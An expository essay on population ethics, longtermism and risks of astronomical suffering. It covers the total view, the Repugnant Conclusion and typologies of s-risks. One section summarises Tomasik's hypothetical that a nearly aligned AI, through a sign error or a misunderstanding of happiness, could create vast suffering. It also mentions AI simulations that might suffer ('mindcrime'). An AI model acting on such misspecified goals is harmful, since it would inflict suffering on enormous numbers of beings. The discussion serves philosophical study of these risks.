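# Population ethics, the far future and risks of astronomical suffering

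## Ranking outcomes and the case for caring about the far future

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many individuals will ever live, who they will be and how well their lives will go. Such choices include whether to have a child and how much a society should spend on preventing human extinction. To judge them, we need to compare a world that contains certain lives with a world that lacks them. An *axiology* is a theory of which outcomes are better or worse than others, and a *population axiology* also ranks outcomes with different numbers of individuals. An outcome is a whole history, including everyone who has ever lived or ever will, so two outcomes may be identical up to today and differ only afterwards.

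A ranking of outcomes nearly settles what to do for consequentialists, who think the right act is always the one with the best outcome. It settles less for people who think that we may not kill one person to save two, or that parents may put their own children first at some cost to the general good. Greaves's survey *Population axiology* argues that they still need an axiology, or ranking of outcomes, because such limits cannot plausibly be so strict that the overall good plays no role. She names two philosophers who disagree, Taurek and Foot. A more radical objection is that no outcome is better overall than another. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) reply that even someone who holds this view has to explain why minor rules and privileges give way when a great deal is at stake, and they expect any explanation to lead to much the same conclusions. Their expectation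 is reasonable, but it is a guess about theories nobody has yet spelled out.

### Welfare levels and the zero level

An individual's *welfare level* is a number representing how well their whole life goes for them. Nearly all of the literature describes an outcome only by who exists and at what welfare level. As Greaves explains, this method holds other factors, such as desert and shared culture, equal across the outcomes being compared, so leaving them out does not imply that they don't matter.

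The numbers must measure how far apart lives are in welfare, not only their order, so that it makes sense to say that one person's gain is twice another's loss. Many theories also need a *zero level*, above which a life is worth living and below which it is not. Suppose that one outcome contains a single life at 10 and another contains three lives at 3. Their totals are 10 and 9. If the zero is moved so that every life scores five points higher, the totals become 15 and 24, and the larger population now has the higher total even though nobody's life has changed. Anyone who adds up welfare to compare populations of different sizes must therefore say where zero lies, and philosophers still disagree about what makes a life worth living.

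When the same people will exist whatever we choose, the position of zero does not affect the ranking. Greaves calls the study of such choices fixed-population ethics. Many real choices fall outside it. Doctors who save a young patient rather than an old one may also make it possible for that patient to have children later, and a government that lets the climate warm may reduce the number of people the Earth can support.

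Knowing how to rank all outcomes with the same number of people would not settle how to rank outcomes with different numbers. Among outcomes with exactly 100 people, the one with the highest total welfare also has the highest average, so there is no need to decide which of the two matters. But an outcome with 100 people at welfare level 10 has a higher average and a lower total (1,000 against 1,200) than one with 200 people at level 6.

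Our choices can also change who exists without changing how many people exist. They can lead to a different sperm fertilising a different egg, so that someone else is born. For this reason, Bostrom (2003) thinks in *Astronomical Waste* that an act with any significant effect on the future will typically lead to a completely different set of future people, and so will leave no particular future person better or worse off than they would otherwise have been.

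### The argument from scale

*Longtermism* is roughly the view that "positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority ..." (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025, *Essays on Longtermism*). The main argument for it is that far more individuals may live after us than are alive now, so even a slight change in their prospects could outweigh anything we do for the present. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, call this kind of reasoning an argument from astronomical scale.

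In his version, Bostrom estimated how many lives an advanced civilisation could sustain with the starlight that now goes unused. He put the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes ours, at about 10¹³, and the computing power that a civilisation might draw from each at 10⁴² operations a second. Simulating a human brain takes perhaps 10¹⁷ operations a second. Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives room for about 10³⁸ simulated people at a time. If each lives for a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster means about 10²⁹ fewer lives. His lower estimate doesn't depend on simulated people being conscious. It assumes ten billion biological humans around each star and still comes to more than 10¹³ lives a second.

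Bostrom argued that this is a case for caution rather than haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, but we are unlikely to bring settlement forward by more than a few decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so a utilitarian who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible should accept a delay of that length to cut by one percentage point the risk that settlement never happens. Bostrom was concerned with *existential risks*, in which an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A civilisation that survived for ever under a brutal dictatorship could meet the second part of that definition. Greaves corrects the first part in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, noting that humanity will die out eventually, if only with the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe lies in dying out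 too early.

Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, spelled out the value judgements on which such sums rest. He divides history into long periods and makes four assumptions:

- How much a period adds to the value of history does not depend on what happens in other periods.
- A period in which people live good lives is better than a period in which nothing of value happens.
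- It makes no difference when a period occurs.
- An uncertain prospect is worth its expected value, which means the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, all added together.

Many economists reject the third assumption and give benefits less weight the later they come. Beckstead answers with an example of Derek Parfit's. Someone buries broken glass in a wood, and a child steps on it either 10 or 110 years from now. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the earlier injury would count as more than a hundred times worse than an identical later one, which is hard to believe.

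He then uses cautious numbers. He supposes a 1 per cent chance that our descendants last a billion years and, if they do, a 1 per cent chance that they spread to other stars and last 100 trillion. The expected length of the future is then at least 10 billion years, so lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million adds 10,000 expected years, or a hundred centuries. If those centuries go about as well as ours, that is a hundred times the gain from making the present century go twice as well as it otherwise would. Beckstead also thinks that a lasting change in values or institutions that made the whole future one per cent better would be worth an enormous amount, and might be easier to bring about than preventing extinction.

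Greaves and MacAskill defend a stronger thesis, which they call axiological strong longtermism. It concerns the most important decisions that people face today, such as how to spend charitable money or which career to follow. In these decisions, they claim, every option that is near-best overall is near-best for the far future, and also does much more good there than in the near future. (By the far future they mean, say, everything more than a hundred years away.)

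Greaves and MacAskill grant that the effects of our actions often fade, which is a natural reason to doubt that we can influence the far future. They reply that the world can enter certain conditions that then last for an extremely long time. Extinction is the obvious example, since humanity will not evolve twice, and permanent totalitarian control of a society might be another. An act that changes the odds of ending up in one such condition rather than another has effects that do not fade.

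They also use malaria bednets, which save a life for about $4,000 (0.025 lives per $100), as a rough ceiling on the good that money can do in the near term. They compare this figure with three ways of making a catastrophe less likely, under three assumptions about how many future lives to expect.

| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
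| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced artificial intelligence safe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets, near-term benefits only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

*Expected lives saved or added (for artificial intelligence, the equivalent in value), from the estimates of Greaves and MacAskill.*

On the two larger estimates, every long-term option comes out ahead. On the smallest, which assumes that humanity never leaves Earth and that digital minds never exist, only work on artificial intelligence does, and the evidence for that option is the weakest. Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard data exist for it. They assume that the chance of catastrophe this century is at least 0.1 per cent and that a well-spent billion dollars would reduce that chance by a hundredth. They also stress that their claim holds for a world that spends very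 little on such work, and they are unsure whether it would still hold if spending were much higher.

The estimate therefore depends heavily on which column is used. Greaves and MacAskill think even 10²⁴ is too low, because the largest scenarios dominate an expected number. A 50 per cent chance that there will be no future people only halves the estimate, while a 0.01 per cent chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to it. Whether such remote possibilities should govern a decision is a serious question, which they list among the weakest points of their case.

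### What the argument assumes about extra lives

The discussion so far has counted a life that never begins as a loss, which is Beckstead's second assumption. He acknowledges that without it, a future full of prosperous people might be no better than one with no sentient life.

Tarsney and Thomas use a small example to show how total and average welfare can rank the same options differently. Ten billion people exist, all at welfare level 1. We can either raise them all to level 2 or leave them as they are and create some number of new people at level 1.5. If we go by total welfare, creating people is better once there are more than about 6.7 billion of them, and its advantage grows without limit as the number rises. If we go by average welfare, creating people is never better, because the average stays below 1.5 however many we add, while the other option raises it to 2.

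Total welfare belongs to a family of theories that Tarsney and Thomas call *additive*, on which the value of the world is the sum of what each individual contributes. Scale matters so much on these theories because twice as many similar lives make twice the difference, for better or worse. On an additive theory, a life at welfare level 1.5 might be too poor to be worth adding, and a trillion such lives would then make the world enormously worse.

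Someone who cares only about people who already exist will interpret Bostrom's figures in another way. Bostrom pointed out that, for such a person, sudden extinction would be terrible mainly because it would cut about 40 years from the life of each of the six billion people then alive. He thought this would be a disaster of roughly the same order as world poverty or disease, provided that none of those people would otherwise survive to enjoy the settlement of space.

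Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, also treats the case for preventing extinction as depending largely on whether future lives will be good, and he finds less agreement about this than one might expect. Bostrom assumed that they would be worth living, because most people think present lives are and because a civilisation able to travel between galaxies could surely arrange at least tolerable conditions. Parfit wrote only that our descendants might make the future very good. Other philosophers expect humans to keep mistreating animals, and perhaps to mistreat digital minds as well. If they are right, the vast number of future lives counts against survival. The scale that would make a good future so valuable also makes s-risks, the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, correspondingly grave.

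Part of the case for longtermism does not depend on extra lives having value. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, observes that vast numbers of people will probably live after us whatever we do, and that their welfare matters as much as ours. Greaves and MacAskill make a similar point about a lasting dictatorship run with the help of artificial intelligence. The population would be huge with or without it, so the only question is how well people would live. This argument is strong, but it still depends partly on population ethics. If Bostrom is right that large choices change who exists, the people in the better future are different from those in the worse one, and we need a theory that can compare the two groups. Some theories do not allow this comparison, and Greaves and MacAskill dismiss them as implausible for that reason.

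### Five futures

An invented example helps show where the theories disagree. In it, the present generation lives the same way in every case, and history then continues in one of five ways. Mogensen frames the value of human survival similarly, by comparing possible worlds that share the actual past but have different futures.

| Future | Lives after the present generation |
|---|---|
| Empty | None |
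| Flourishing | 100 lives at +10 |
| Mixed | 100 lives at +10 and 1 life at −50 |
| Crowded | 2,000 lives at +1 |
| Hellish | 10 lives at −50 |

The numbers are made up and small enough to check by hand. A life at +10 is very good, a life at +1 is barely worth living, and a life at −50 is dreadful for whoever lives it. The lives need not be human. Flourishing and Mixed are identical except for one wretched individual. Crowded has twenty times as many lives as Flourishing, each with very little wellbeing.

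Writing −50 and +10 on a single line assumes that suffering and happiness share a common scale, which some philosophers deny. On some theories, the number of people in the present generation and how well they live also matter, but the example does not yet specify either. Later sections rank the five futures by each view.

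## What risks of astronomical suffering are

The term *s-risk*, short for suffering risk, goes back to the writer Brian Tomasik. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), Tomasik argued that a civilisation that spread into space would probably multiply suffering even if humane people governed it, because it could use the energy of the stars to run far more minds than the Earth can support. He estimated a roughly 70 per cent chance that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevented. This estimate doesn't count happiness, and Tomasik acknowledges that some people think the extra happiness would make up for the extra suffering.

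David Althaus and Lukas Gloor took up the idea in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They complained that people who discuss the far future tend to imagine either extinction or utopia, and that the phrase "existential risk" lumps extinction together with futures full of suffering, which many people would consider worse. Max Daniel, from the same group, introduced s-risks to newcomers in a 2017 talk, which the group published as *S-risks*. Tobias Baumann (2017) also wrote a general introduction.

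### How much suffering counts as astronomical

These writers differ on how much suffering an s-risk must involve. Daniel defines an s-risk as a risk of "severe suffering on a cosmic scale" that would vastly exceed all the suffering on Earth so far. Baumann says in *A typology of s-risks* (2018) that the total would have to exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude, or thousands of times or more. Factory farming is not an s-risk by that standard, although he regards it as the closest thing to a precedent.

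In the version of their essay last edited in 2019, Althaus and Gloor say that an s-risk must bring about an amount of suffering that is significant compared with expected future suffering, rather than past suffering. They count only suffering that our actions could affect.

The two tests can give different results. If all the suffering on Earth so far is one unit, an event that would add 100 units passes Daniel's test whatever else happens. If we expect 1,000 units in the future, it also passes Althaus and Gloor's test, since a tenth of the total is surely significant. But if there is also a 1 per cent chance of an unrelated disaster that would bring 100 million units, expected future suffering is at least a million units, and 100 units look trivial. Althaus and Gloor's test is useful for deciding which problems are largest, but it makes the status of one event depend on how likely other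 events are. Daniel's is easier to apply, and later writers mostly follow him.

Neither test depends on what share of all beings suffer. In a review of Baumann's book *Avoiding the Worst*, Mat Rozas (2023) argues that this leads to odd results. If our descendants filled the universe and had wonderful lives, except that each felt a very mild discomfort for a few minutes, the total discomfort would be astronomical and the future would count as a serious s-risk. Rozas suggests looking instead at average wellbeing or at the number of lives that contain more bad than good, but grants that both alternatives have unpalatable implications too.

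The example is a good objection to any definition that mentions only total suffering. It is weaker against the definition that Knutsson (2025) quotes from Baumann's book in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction*, because that definition requires the suffering to be severe. Defining s-risks by average suffering would also have a strange result, because adding happy people could make an s-risk disappear without making any of the victims better off.

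Rozas also finds the threshold arbitrary and would prefer to call any prospect of "substantial amounts of suffering" an s-risk, which could include the rise of factory farming. Any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary, but one this low would include many ordinary disasters, and the term would no longer single out the futures that worried Tomasik.

### S-risks and existential risks

Althaus and Gloor imagine a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals in which some event creates 10²⁵ unhappy ones. They count this event as an s-risk, although the unhappy individuals would make up only about one in ten billion of that future's population. There would still be more than a thousand trillion of them for every person alive today.

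Suppose each happy life counts as +10 and each unhappy life as −50, as in the five futures. The happy lives add up to 10³⁶, and the unhappy lives subtract 5 × 10²⁶, or half a billionth of that sum. If we may add and subtract in this way, the future has almost all the value it could have had, so the event has not drastically curtailed humanity's potential and is not an existential risk. Althaus and Gloor allow only that it might be one in a weak sense, since the future would have been better if the 10²⁵ unhappy lives had been happy.

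Daniel originally presented s-risks as a kind of existential risk. He started from a chart of Bostrom's that sorts risks by their scope, meaning how many individuals they affect, and by their severity, meaning how badly they affect each one. A fatal car crash is severe but small in scope. Extinction affects all later generations and removes everything valuable. Daniel placed s-risks beyond extinction on both measures, because they could affect all sentient life in the universe and would create things that are positively bad. (The Future of Life Institute's *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*, a podcast, uses the word "hellish" for this degree of severity.)

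In 2019 the Center on Long-Term Risk added a qualification to Daniel's text. If suffering fills a quarter of the universe and happiness fills the rest, someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering might see this as humanity's full potential. An s-risk would then have come about without an existential catastrophe. Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) gives an example of each combination of the two.

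| | S-risk | Not an s-risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Existential risk** | Uncontrolled artificial intelligence | An empty universe |
| **Not an existential risk** | Suffering computer processes that are useful to a thriving civilisation | A utopian future |

Four of the five futures would fit this table if their populations were astronomically large. Hellish belongs at the top left, Empty at the top right, Mixed at the bottom left and Flourishing at the bottom right. Crowded is harder to place, because a life at +1 might be dull and painless or contain agony and slightly more joy. Crowded would be an s-risk only if many of its lives contained such agony.

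Baumann points out that the table depends on what "potential" means. People who think a cosmic future is worth having only if it contains no severe suffering would count every s-risk as an existential risk and leave the bottom left of the table empty. An entry on the discussion site LessWrong also classes s-risks as existential risks under Bostrom's original definition. The disagreement is about values, because two people could agree on how many beings will suffer in Althaus and Gloor's example and still disagree about whether humanity has lost its potential.

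### Agreeing that s-risks are bad

One can accept these definitions without thinking that suffering matters more than happiness. The total view ranks outcomes by their sum of welfare, so every life at −50 lowers the sum by 50. Its supporters therefore have a reason to prevent Althaus and Gloor's 10²⁵ unhappy lives, and a very strong one if nothing else is at stake. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) call preventing s-risks a common interest of many value systems.

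People disagree about how much priority to give preventing s-risks when it competes with other aims, such as humanity's survival. Classical utilitarians, who give happiness and suffering equal weight, may think survival is more important because a good future could contain so much happiness. People with suffering-focused views prioritize reducing suffering. Baumann says that he concentrates on s-risks because he finds severe suffering most morally urgent, and that one can share his concern and still think a utopian future is quite possible.

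He reports Althaus's suggestion for separating the moral question from the factual one. We first estimate how much suffering the future will contain for each unit of happiness, then decide how many units of happiness would make up for one unit of suffering. The higher the product of these two numbers, the stronger the case for working on s-risks rather than on extinction. For example, we might expect one unit of suffering for every thousand of happiness. Someone who thinks ten units of happiness make up for one of suffering gets a product of 0.01 and will think the happiness easily outweighs the suffering. Someone who requires 10,000 units gets a product of 10 and will think the same future is worse than nothing. The method assumes that enough happiness can always make up for suffering, which many people with suffering-focused views deny.

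Daniel argues that even if s-risks are the worst risks, it doesn't follow that we should work on them first. "Worst" here covers only scope and severity, and we also need to know how probable s-risks are, whether we can do anything about them and how many people are already trying.

### By-products, cruelty and nature

Nearly every s-risk that these writers describe involves creating new beings. Knutsson explains that if the number of individuals were fixed, their lives might be long and horrible, but only so many could suffer. Baumann sorts s-risks by what would cause the suffering. He offers his examples as informed guesses and thinks the real dangers may be ones nobody has thought of, just as medieval scholars could not have foreseen the atomic bomb.

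*Incidental* s-risks are by-products of pursuing some other goal. Someone finds an efficient way to get what they want, the method causes suffering, and they either do not care or are unwilling to switch to a kinder but less efficient method. Factory farming works like this. Hardly anyone wants farm animals to suffer, but many people want cheap meat, and the cheapest way to produce it makes the animals miserable.

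Baumann thinks the same could happen with digital minds, if computers can be conscious. He asks us to imagine replacing the neurons in a brain one by one with chips that do the same job. It is hard to say when the brain would stop being conscious. This gives some support to the idea that a computer could be conscious, but a sceptic could reply that consciousness might fade gradually, and Baumann accepts that the question is still open.

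If digital minds can be conscious, people might create them in enormous numbers because they are useful. Some might learn through something like pain, since pain evolved as an effective way for animals to learn. Daniel compares this to the way humans learn not to touch a hot plate. We have no reliable way to detect sentience in a system very different from a brain, and Daniel suggests that the first digital minds might be unable to use language and so could not complain. We could then cause suffering on a vast scale without noticing.

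Tomasik worries that parts of a program could suffer too, not only whole digital workers. These *suffering subroutines* would resemble the processes behind pain in our own brains. An advanced AI might also run detailed simulations of people to predict their behavior, and the simulated people might suffer. Bostrom calls this *mindcrime*.

Althaus and Gloor concede that the same processes could produce happiness by accident. They reply that preventing suffering matters at least somewhat more than creating happiness, and that more arrangements of matter would contain serious suffering than would contain something we value highly. The first claim is a moral judgement that a classical utilitarian would reject, and the second is a conjecture.

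*Agential* s-risks come from someone who intends to cause harm. Baumann's examples of motives include sadism, hatred of another group and the desire for revenge. He notes that penal systems have often inflicted extraordinarily cruel punishments. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* compares agential s-risks to the cruelty of dictators. Future technology might allow people with such motives to harm far more victims for far longer.

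Threats could lead to deliberate harm even if nobody enjoyed causing it. Suppose two powerful groups are in conflict, and only one of them cares about suffering. Because that group cares, the other can pressure it by threatening to create a huge number of suffering beings unless it gets its way. If the compassionate group refuses, the other may carry out the threat so that people will believe its next one.

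Daniel illustrates the motive with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. A technician wants a digital copy of a woman to run her owner's house. When the copy refuses, he speeds up her experience so that she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. He does this only to make her obey. Daniel thinks accidents and conflicts of this kind are much more likely to cause s-risks than people who want suffering for its own sake.

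*Natural* s-risks involve no powerful agent. Wild animals suffer from hunger, disease, injury and predators, and there may be other planets where life is like this. Baumann finds natural s-risks less worrying than the other kinds, partly because we have seen no sign of life elsewhere. He also points out that if such suffering already exists, "risk" is not quite the right word, since the risk is that we will fail to relieve it when we could.

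Humans might carry wild animals to other planets. Baumann classes this as an incidental s-risk because the suffering would be a side effect of pursuing another goal, such as making a planet habitable or fulfilling what some people see as a duty to spread life through the galaxy. Many animals die painfully soon after birth, so even a planet where life had been successfully established could contain immense suffering. This could happen without artificial minds. Tomasik doubts that settlers would need to transform planets, since that would take thousands of years and he expects digital minds, which don't need living planets, to arrive much sooner. In the long term, he worries more about people sending small capsules of living things into space.

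### Could a nearly aligned AI be worse?

Discussions of dangerous AI often use the example of a *paperclip maximizer*, an imaginary machine that cares only about making as many paperclips as possible. *Alignment* is the effort to build AI systems that pursue human values instead. In an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik argues that getting closer to alignment may not always lead to a better result, because an AI that almost shares our values will be interested in the kinds of beings that can suffer.

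In one of Tomasik's examples, programmers give an AI a perfect description of human values and tell it to bring about as much of what we value as possible. An error changes a plus sign to a minus sign, so the AI brings about as little as possible and fills the galaxies with torment. A paperclip maximizer would have no reason to aim for torment. Tomasik compares the error to one from 2016, when an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign meant to call a fraudulent email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate".

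In another example, people ask an AI to create as many happy beings as it can, but it slightly misunderstands what happiness requires, and the beings it creates suffer from severe mental illness. Tomasik considers this a little more realistic than the example with the reversed sign.

He also roughly calculates how much a small chance of a reversed sign could matter. Suppose the future will otherwise contain one millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI that cares about reducing suffering can prevent at most that millionth, but if its sign is reversed, it will create the maximum. So if the chance of a reversal is greater than about one in a million, giving the AI this concern does more harm than good in expectation. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and is undecided about whether its conclusion is true. The calculation also relies on letting very small probabilities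 govern our choices.

There are several reasons to doubt the broader claim. Tomasik himself says that programmers could guard against a reversed sign with error-correcting memory, repeated checks and independent teams. The AI that misunderstands happiness might still know enough about human values to avoid the worst agonies, whereas a paperclip maximizer would have no such restraint. A nearly aligned AI might also misunderstand consciousness and create far fewer conscious beings than a fully aligned one would. Tomasik also argued in his earlier essay that a paperclip maximizer would cause suffering too, since it might experiment on sentient creatures and build sentient robots to run its factories.

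The argument therefore shows that a near miss could be worse than a complete failure, but not that it usually would be. Tomasik pictures the danger of near misses as a curve that rises and then falls as alignment research progresses. With no research there would be no near misses, because nobody would have aimed at human values, and perfect research would prevent them. Whether further research makes near misses more or less likely depends on which side of the peak we are on. The curve leaves out every other way an AI could cause suffering.

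## The total view

On the total view, one outcome is better than another when its sum of welfare is greater. Suppose outcome A contains n individuals with welfare levels a₁ to aₙ, and outcome B contains m individuals with levels b₁ to bₘ. Then A is at least as good as B if and only if

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ ≥ b₁ + b₂ + … + bₘ.

Greaves writes total welfare as the number of individuals multiplied by their average welfare. An outcome can therefore improve because people live better or because more people live good lives, and both kinds of improvement count equally. Adding a life at +10 makes an outcome better by ten, whoever else exists.

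The present generation contributes the same amount of welfare to each of the five futures, so we can compare them by adding up only the welfare of the lives that follow.

| Future | Sum | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Crowded | 2,000 × 1 | 2,000 |
| Flourishing | 100 × 10 | 1,000 |
| Mixed | 100 × 10 − 50 | 950 |
| Empty | none | 0 |
| Hellish | 10 × (−50) | −500 |

Mixed comes a little below Flourishing and far above Empty. Its hundred happy lives could make up for another nineteen wretched ones before the future became no better than extinction. Crowded comes first, but if we have misjudged its 2,000 lives and each is really worth −1, its total is −2,000 and it falls from best to worst.

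### Why add up?

The view needs only one principle, which Michael Huemer states in *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008): worthwhile lives are good, and more of a good thing is better. Some good things, such as money and travel, do matter less the more of them we have. A hundred dollars means a lot to a pauper and almost nothing to a millionaire, and a thirteenth visit to Paris is usually less exciting than the first. Huemer explains that this happens because each extra dollar or visit adds less to our welfare. His explanation doesn't apply to happy lives, because an extra unit of welfare cannot add less than a unit of welfare.

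On the total view, the value of a life also does not depend on unrelated lives. When we decide whether to bring some people into existence, it seems irrelevant how many people live on a distant planet or how happy they are. Jacob Nebel calls this idea *separability* in *Totalism without Repugnance* (2022). Adding up welfare guarantees it, because people unaffected by a choice add the same amount to the total under each option.

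Huemer also argues that if anthropologists discovered that our species was much older than we had thought, we would have no less reason to avoid a nuclear war. It would be odd to think that our descendants' lives were less valuable because more people had lived before them. And if adding happy people later is good however many came before, he sees no reason why adding them elsewhere in space should be different.

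Finally, the total view gives each outcome a single number, so its ranking can never be circular. Many theories avoid circular rankings, but few do so as easily. Someone who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A could be led to pay a small fee for each exchange and end up with what they started with, but less money.

None of this settles whether anyone has a duty to create happy people. As Greaves notes, a moral reason to have a child may be weak, and other considerations may easily override it.

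### Extinction as a loss or a gain

If future lives are good on average, the total view implies that extinction would be an enormous loss, and Mogensen points out that the deaths of everyone now alive would be a very small part of it. The lowest estimate of future lives that Greaves and MacAskill use is 10¹⁴. If those lives would be about as good as ours, the eight billion people alive today would account for less than a ten-thousandth of the welfare at stake.

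By the same arithmetic, those 10¹⁴ lives add 2 × 10¹⁴ to the value of the world if their average welfare is +2, but subtract the same amount if it is −2. In the second case, extinction would prevent a loss of 2 × 10¹⁴. On the total view, humanity's survival matters only because humans have welfare and affect the welfare of others.

On the total view, survival can be worse than extinction even if most people have good lives. Suppose a future contains 90 lives at +5 and 10 at −50. Nine people in ten are glad to be alive, but the total is 450 − 500 = −50, so Empty is better. Someone who holds the total view must therefore judge how bad the worst lives will be, and how common, before calling extinction a catastrophe. Bostrom and Beckstead reach their conclusion partly because they are optimistic about future lives.

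### The Repugnant Conclusion

On the total view, Crowded is better than Flourishing because it has enough people to give it a higher total, although each of their lives is barely worth living. Derek Parfit named the general result the *Repugnant Conclusion*: for any population of excellent lives, some larger population of lives barely worth living is better. Ten billion people at +10 have a total of 100 billion, and slightly more than 100 billion people at +1 have a higher total. The people in the larger population might never suffer and have nothing to enjoy except, in Parfit's phrase, "muzak and potatoes". The larger population might also be nonhuman, as when Nebel imagines a vast number of oysters, each with a short life of mild pleasure, replacing ten billion flourishing humans.

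Many philosophers reject the total view because of this result. Huemer accepts the result and defends it with an argument that does not assume we should add up welfare. He compares three worlds.

| World | Inhabitants | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million |
| A+ | The same people at 101, and 99 million others at 1 | 200 million |
| Z | The same 100 million people as in A+, all at 3 | 300 million |

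A+ seems better than A, because the original million are slightly happier and the newcomers have lives they are glad to live. Z seems better than A+, because it has the same inhabitants with a higher total, a higher average and no inequality. If Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A. The argument is a variant of Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox, and anyone who wants to avoid its conclusion has to reject one of the three steps.

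Most opponents reject the first. Some deny that we should count the welfare of people who exist in only one of the two worlds. Huemer replies that this doesn't help, because A+ is still better for the million people who exist in both. An opponent would have to say that the additional people make A+ worse, even though their lives are worth living and everyone else is better off. Some theories do imply this, but it is an uncomfortable implication.

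Huemer also thinks we have reason to distrust our reaction to Z:

- We tend to ask which world we would rather live in, and this question ignores how many people each world contains.
- We cannot picture large numbers. A million and a billion happy people feel much the same to us.
- We underestimate how small amounts add up. If you could fold a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick in half fifty times, it would be about 18 million miles thick.
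- We find it hard to judge lives near zero, and could easily mistake a life at 2 for a life at −1.

These explanations are plausible, and the last is a particular problem for anyone who relies on their intuition about Crowded. They show that our dislike of Z is weak evidence, but Huemer still needs positive arguments that Z is better than A.

One argument starts with a single person's pleasures. Suppose that watching a music video and eating a cucumber sandwich would each put Sue at welfare level 10 for five minutes. It seems just as good for her to enjoy them one after the other, at level 10 for ten minutes, as to enjoy them together, at level 20 for five. Now suppose that Sue enjoys the video and ceases to exist, and that Mary, who is exactly like her, appears and eats the sandwich. Huemer thinks this is as good as Sue enjoying both. If he is right, we can halve welfare and double the number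 of people without making things worse, and we can repeat this until excellent lives have been replaced by many more lives barely worth living.

The step that replaces Sue with Mary is doubtful. Many people would say that Mary's arrival does not make up for the loss of Sue's early death. Huemer replies that each five-minute period, considered on its own, is equally good in both histories, so the histories must be equally good as a whole. But this assumes that the value of a history is the sum of the values of its parts, which is very close to what his opponents deny.

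Huemer's example of a family is more persuasive. Jon and Mary have two children and would be slightly worse off with a third. A friend advises them that it would be better not to have another, and most of us would find the advice reasonable. They go ahead anyway, and their daughter Sally has a good life. Twenty years later, the friend says it would have been better if Sally had never been born. This repeats the earlier advice in the past tense, and nothing unexpected has happened since, so both statements should be true or both false, but the second sounds wrong. Huemer concludes that we undervalue people who do not exist yet, and that a happy new life can make up for a small loss to others. One could instead conclude that we are biased towards people we have met, because the example shows only that one of our two reactions is mistaken, not which one.

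Other defenders of the Repugnant Conclusion suggest that a life barely worth living is better than it sounds, and that prosperous people in rich countries may already have such lives. Life in Crowded might then be like life in an ordinary suburb. Nebel argues that this makes another implication of the total view harder to accept. If we add up welfare, then for any number of horrible lives, some number of lives just below zero would be worse. If comfortable lives today are only just above zero, lives just below zero are only slightly worse than those. Enough such lives would then be worse than billions of people being tortured all their lives.

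### Humans and other animals

The Repugnant Conclusion may matter in practice to the value of human survival. Mogensen observes that human civilisation takes up land and resources that could support far more wild animals. If most wild animals have lives barely worth living, and far more of them would exist without us, then choosing whether humanity survives is partly a choice between a population like Flourishing and one like Crowded. The total view could then favour extinction even if every human life were excellent.

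The conclusion reverses if wild animals' lives are mostly bad, since we would then improve the world by reducing their numbers. Our farms count against us, however, because they create very large numbers of animals whose lives may not be worth living. Mogensen stresses how uncertain this is. He does not try to establish whether the wild animals we displace lose more welfare than humans gain, and he notes that only a technological civilisation might be able to protect the biosphere when the Sun grows too bright in about a billion years. On the total view, we have to count all these effects, even though they are difficult to estimate.

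### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

Nobody in Crowded has a bad life. But a future containing everyone in Crowded and everyone in Hellish would have 2,000 lives at +1 and ten at −50, for a total of 2,000 − 500 = 1,500. On the total view, this future is better than Flourishing, in which a hundred people live very well and nobody suffers.

This is an instance of the *Very Repugnant Conclusion*, which says that for any population of excellent lives and any number of terrible lives, there is some number of lives barely worth living that, together with the terrible lives, would make a better outcome than the excellent lives alone. With the numbers used in the five futures, it takes fifty barely good lives to cancel out each terrible life, and a thousand more to match Flourishing. A future with ten terrible lives therefore needs 1,501 barely good lives to be better than Flourishing, and one with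 a million terrible lives needs 50,001,001.

Huemer's defence is weaker here. In the first step of his argument, everyone in A+, including the newcomers, is at least content with the change from A. The ten people at −50 would wish they had never been born, and the slight happiness of strangers does not benefit them. His explanations of our biases help somewhat, since we are no better at imagining 50 million lives in this case than in the other. But it seems unlikely that our difficulty with large numbers explains our horror at the victims' lives.

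He does offer an argument that good lives can make up for bad ones. Suppose we could create a million people who are at least slightly happy and one who is slightly unhappy. If this were bad, it would also be bad for humanity to continue, because more than one person in a million in every generation is unhappy. But the one bad life is only slightly bad, so the argument gives less support to a trade in which the bad lives are full of torment. A supporter of the total view can reply that once we add up welfare, there is no natural place to stop. This is true, and it is why some philosophers would rather change how we add it up.

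### Two dimensions of welfare

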